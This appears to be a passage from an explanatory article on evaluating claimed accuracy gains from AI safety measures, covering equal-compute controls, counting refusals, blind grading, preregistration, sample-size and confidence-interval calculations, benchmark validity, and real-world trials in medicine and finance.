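A vendor whose system went from 62.5% to 77.5% would probably advertise a 24% gain rather than a 15-point one, so it makes sense to design a test around the relative gain.

### Three versions of one system

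If the safety measure is a second model that checks each diagnosis for dangerous mistakes, the tester first compares the same system with and without that check, under otherwise matched conditions. Ranking different models can't isolate the check's effect.

The check uses extra computing, which could improve the answers by itself. The test therefore also needs a third version that uses the same amount of computing without a safety purpose, for instance by answering each case several times and taking the most common diagnosis. Suppose accuracy is 62.5% for the plain system, 77.5% with the check and 74.5% with repeated answers. The check raised accuracy by 15 points, or 24%, but repeated answers alone would have raised it by 12 points. The check's advantage over repeated answers is 3 points, a relative gain of 4%.

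Fairer comparisons have erased many gains of this kind. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of several AI agents working on a problem together. In 123 comparisons, the agents beat a single model that answered once, but in 53 of these they no longer did when the single model could also answer several times. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, debate among five agents made the result worse. A vote among the agents was right 74.7% of the time before they debated, and their answers were right 71.5% of the time afterwards. Debate looked beneficial only in comparison with single answers, which were right 67.0% of the time.

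These numbers don't show how common the problem is across AI research, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits. Also, only 15 of the 53 lost advantages had originally been clearly larger than chance.

Some gains remain when the methods being compared use about the same amount of computing. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes a system of coordinated checkers that look for defects in artificial websites on which AI agents practise. The system raised the share of practice tasks that were feasible to 87.4%, from 70.4% with a single checker that used about as much computing. This is a relative gain of 24%, but it comes from comparing two ways of checking and is unrelated to medicine or finance.

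Under the rule in *PACE*, a tester can credit the check with a gain only if the check beats a control that used at least as much computing. If a control that used less does equally well, the tester can already rule out the gain. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends recording six resources: reasoning tokens (the words and word fragments a model produces while thinking), total tokens, money, waiting time, the number of separate answers, and calls to outside tools.

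The tester should record how much computing each version used, because a model may not use all it is allowed. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single models and groups of agents equal allowances of reasoning tokens. The single models did about as well or better at every allowance except the smallest. But Google's Gemini 2.5 models, working alone, showed much less reasoning than they were allowed. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), single models were allowed to write ten times as much as usual, but all stopped before reaching the limit.

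A stricter control keeps the check in place but makes its content irrelevant. In an experiment on debating agents, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced each agent's messages with messages about a different question. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 56.7% with the real messages and 55.0% with the irrelevant ones, so the content of the debate contributed very little. A tester could similarly show the diagnostic system's main model a safety review of a different patient.

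Safety training adds no computing once the system is in use, so it needs a different control. The control would be a copy of the model given the same amount of further training on ordinary examples.

### Cases, graders and unanswered questions

The cases should be new and unpublished, because a model may have seen a published question and its answer during training. If every version has memorised the answers, the measure has little room to improve accuracy. If the safety training included similar questions, as it may have done with Aveni's FinLLM, the version with the measure has an unfair advantage. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 38.2% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. It recommends keeping some questions private. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models did significantly worse when given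 new questions of the same kind.

The graders shouldn't know which version produced an answer, since someone who expects the safer version to be better may mark it more generously. The tester should also remove clues to the version, such as a notice that a second model has checked the diagnosis. If a language model grades the answers, it should have the same instructions for every version, and doctors should check a sample of its grades.

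The test has to count refusals and abstentions in the total number of cases. Suppose a system gets 625 of 1,000 cases right without the safety measure. With the measure, it declines 200 cases and gets 620 of the other 800 right. Its accuracy on the cases it answers is 77.5%, a relative gain of 24% over the original 62.5%, even though it got five fewer cases right.

Each version should also answer every case several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. The smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points if each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points if it answers each question ten times. More repetition helps less and less, because the models are still answering the same 198 questions.

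Testers sometimes reduce the variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Miller advises against this unless people will use the system at that setting, because a lower temperature changes the model's behaviour and can even make the average score less certain.

### A plan fixed in advance

A tester who tries enough variations may find a gain by accident. Suppose the measure has no effect, and the tester tries 11 versions of the test with different wordings and settings. If the 11 results are independent, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant difference is 43%.

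Researchers should publish the test plan before collecting results. The plan should state the main outcome, the number of cases, how unanswered questions will be handled and how the results will be analyzed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting AI tests, also calls for a statement of the claim the test is meant to support.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a stronger version of this. The researchers ran 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered a fixed plan in March 2026, and then applied it to six models released later. They couldn't have chosen the plan to suit the results, because those models weren't available yet. An AI company could do the same by publishing its test plan before it trains its next model.

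Researchers may have good reasons to depart from a plan, but they should report the result both ways. For IatroBench, the test of medical omissions, Gringras registered a plan to exclude empty answers but then gave GPT-5.2's empty answers the worst possible score. He lists the change and reports that GPT-5.2's result wasn't statistically significant under the original rule (p = 0.08), so readers can see that the way he scored empty answers affected the finding.

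### Evidence that the measure reduced harm

A gain in accuracy is evidence about safety only if the measure also made the system safer. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) show why a test should measure accuracy and safety together. Researchers at Canada's National Research Council, they gave four small models further training on tasks such as school mathematics. Such training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new examples are harmless. The researchers compared ordinary training with SafeLoRA, which corrects parameter changes that depart too far from the direction of the model's original alignment training.

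The table shows results for two of the models, first without SafeLoRA and then with it. In each case, the researchers chose the most accurate version they had trained.

| Model and task | Accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.46 → 67.78 | 6.93 → 3.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.07 → 69.93 | 3.62 → 6.72 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 76.80 → 81.58 | 7.03 → 5.86 |
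| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.73 → 75.93 | 5.71 → 9.74 |

One safety measure made Qwen3-8B safer and more accurate on mathematics, but it made both models tested less accurate and more harmful on science questions. Testing only Qwen3-8B on mathematics would have missed the worse results.

The accuracy and harm figures also have to come from the same version of the model. For Llama on mathematics, the safest SafeLoRA version gave harmful answers only 2.50% of the time, but its accuracy was 49.73%. A developer who advertised 67.78% accuracy with 2.50% harmful answers would be combining results from different versions.

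The classifier that judges harm can be wrong too. After training on multiple-choice questions, some of the Qwen models replied to safety questions with a single letter, and the classifier, Llama Guard, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. For Qwen3-4B, the measured rate of harmful answers was 48.74% after ordinary training on these questions and 5.75% with SafeLoRA. Some of that improvement may come from the model writing sentences again. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of answers alongside their safety.

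A model's measured safety also depends on the benchmark. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B appeared safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another. A tester who chooses the benchmark after seeing both results can report the more flattering one.

### Results to report

A full report on the diagnostic system might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Result | No measure | Safety check | Equal computing |
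|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers per 1,000 cases | 625 | 775 | 745 |
| Severe errors per 1,000 cases | 40 | 20 | 38 |
| Share of cases answered | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Median latency | 10 s | 14 s | 11 s |
| 95th-percentile latency | 18 s | 35 s | 20 s |
| Computing cost per case | $0.10 | $0.14 | $0.14 |
| User's median time to a correct decision | 12 min | 11 min | 11 min |

The best reason to use this check is that it halves the number of severe errors, which a headline about a 24% gain in accuracy would leave out. Repeated answers give nearly the same accuracy but prevent hardly any of those errors.

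The 95th-percentile latency is the wait that 95% of requests don't exceed. It matters because a check may greatly delay a few requests, for instance by sending them back for a second attempt, while hardly changing the median.

Time to a correct decision covers everything the user does, including reading the answer, correcting it, and looking elsewhere after a refusal. In the example, the check adds four seconds to the typical wait but saves the user a minute overall. The report should also give the number of users who never reached a correct decision. Otherwise a system that helps only with easy cases will look fast.

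Combining the results into one score would hide differences between them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared four alignment training methods on factual accuracy, safety, conciseness, proactivity and diversity. No method led on all five. Two were best for factual accuracy, but only one of them was also among the best for safety.

### How many cases the test needs

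The smaller the gain, the more cases it takes to distinguish it from chance. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). If each version gets a separate group of cases, the number needed per group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies without and with the measure, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 from the power. For a rise from 62.5% to 77.5%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.234 + 0.174) / 0.0225, or about 143 cases per group.

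| Gain to detect | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 62.5% to 86.5% (24 points) | 48 |
| 62.5% to 77.5% (24% relative gain) | 143 |
| 62.5% to 71.5% (24% fewer errors) | 425 |

A test with 143 cases per group could show that the check beats the plain system, but not that it beats the equal-computing control. Detecting the 3-point difference between the control (74.5%) and the check (77.5%) would take about 3,200 cases per group. Detecting a fall in severe errors from 4% to 2% would take about 1,140 per group. The test needs enough cases for whichever comparison relevant to the claim requires the most.

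#### Why the same cases can serve both versions

A test usually needs fewer cases if both versions answer the same ones. Some patients are easier to diagnose than others, and if each version gets a separate group, one may get more of the easy patients by luck.

Only the cases on which exactly one version is right can show which version is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that the smallest detectable gain therefore depends on how often the versions disagree in this way. If d is the share of such cases and g is the gain, then:

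n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / g²

Suppose the check corrects 20% of the cases and spoils 5%. Then d is 0.25 and g is 0.15, so the test needs about 88 cases. A test with two separate groups would need 286, with 143 in each group. If the check corrected 30% and spoiled 15%, the gain would be the same, but the test would need 157 cases.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared paired and unpaired tests on 40 real pairs of models. Miller's formula for unpaired results required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39 times.

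Pairing doesn't help if the test is too small. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o mini on the same German questions. In one set-up their accuracy differed by 14.3 points, almost as much as in the 24% example, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.39).

### An interval around the gain

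A published gain should come with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Suppose 200 cases produce these results:

| | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|
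| Right without the check | 115 | 10 |
| Wrong without the check | 40 | 35 |

Accuracy is 125 out of 200 without the check and 155 out of 200 with it, a gain of 15 points. Miller recommends calculating the uncertainty from the difference on each case. For answers that are either right or wrong, the standard error is approximately:

√[(d − g²) / n] = √[(0.25 − 0.0225) / 200] = 0.034, or 3.4 points

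The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 8.4 to 21.6 points. Ignoring the pairing would widen it to about 6 to 24 points.

The relative gain is between about 12% and 37%. This result would be strong evidence that the check improves accuracy, but weak evidence that the improvement is 24% rather than 15% or 30%.

Counting related questions as independent makes the interval too narrow. For example, a model that misreads a company's annual report may get all ten questions about it wrong. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large. A test with that much overlap needs roughly nine times as many questions to be as precise as one with independent questions.

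### Whether the benchmark measures the right thing

Even a precise gain is of little use if the benchmark doesn't measure what its name suggests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They expected benchmarks for the same quality to rank the models similarly, but for safety qualities the rankings often agreed only weakly, perhaps because the designers understood each quality differently.

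Some benchmarks seemed to measure the wrong quality. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that companies often report no other bias benchmark when they release a model. A company could therefore appear to have reduced its model's bias when it had only improved the model's reasoning.

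*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of evidence that a test is valid. One is content validity, which means the test covers the whole ability being tested. A test of diagnosis made up of textbook cases would lack it, because real patients leave out symptoms and have several illnesses at once. Another is criterion validity, which means the scores agree with an outside result. For a diagnostic system, that might be the number of illnesses that doctors later discover it missed.

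Convenient questions can also be unrepresentative in less obvious ways. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers, which are common in company accounts.

### Separate results for medicine and finance

A claim about both medical diagnosis and financial analysis needs a separate result for each. Suppose a measure raises accuracy from 62.5% to 92.5% in medicine and leaves it at 62.5% in finance. With equal numbers of cases, the combined accuracy rises from 62.5% to 77.5%, and a vendor could advertise a 24% gain "in medicine and finance" although finance did not improve.

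The two fields also need different definitions of a severe error. In medicine it may be a failure to recommend a needed test, as it often was in NOHARM, and in finance it may be a wrong figure that would score zero on Finance Agent. The harm from leaving a question unanswered also differs. Each field therefore needs its own cases, graders and sample size.

### Trials in real work

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. A better benchmark score may not lead to better work, because people can ignore a correct answer or spend too long checking it. The physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues may have ignored correct answers.

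To test the diagnostic check in a hospital, researchers could randomly assign doctors to use the AI system with or without the check. Both groups need the AI system, since comparing them with doctors who have no AI would measure the benefit of AI instead. The main outcome could be the share of patients correctly diagnosed within a fixed time, as judged by specialists who don't know which version the doctor used.

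Such a trial needs more cases than a benchmark. A doctor can't diagnose the same patient twice without remembering the first attempt, so the paired method is seldom available. Patients of the same doctor also count as related cases. If each doctor sees 20 patients and 5% of the variation in results comes from differences between doctors, the number of patients per group has to rise by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, from 143 to 279.

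A hospital may also reasonably refuse to switch off a safeguard that protects patients. It could instead run the check silently and record what the check would have changed, much as Penda Health recorded alerts without showing them to half of its clinicians. This would measure the quality of the warnings but not whether clinicians act on them. The hospital could also compare two safeguards, which is safer for patients but can't show how either compares with having none.

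Researchers could randomly assign financial analysts to the two versions and measure how long each takes to finish a report that passes an expert's review. If the system answers 24% sooner but the analyst spends the saved time correcting the answer, the work is no faster.

### A checklist for published percentages

These questions are roughly in order of how quickly they can rule out a claim:

- What is the percentage a percentage of, and what was the figure before the measure?
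- Did the testers run the same system with and without the measure?
- Did they count refusals and unanswered questions?
- Did harm fall in the same version that produced the accuracy figure?
- Did the measure beat a control with at least as much computing?
- Were the cases new to the model, and did the graders not know which version they were marking?
- Did the testers publish their plan before they saw the results?
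- How wide is the confidence interval?
- Is there a separate result for the field in question, and did people in that field do better work or finish it sooner?
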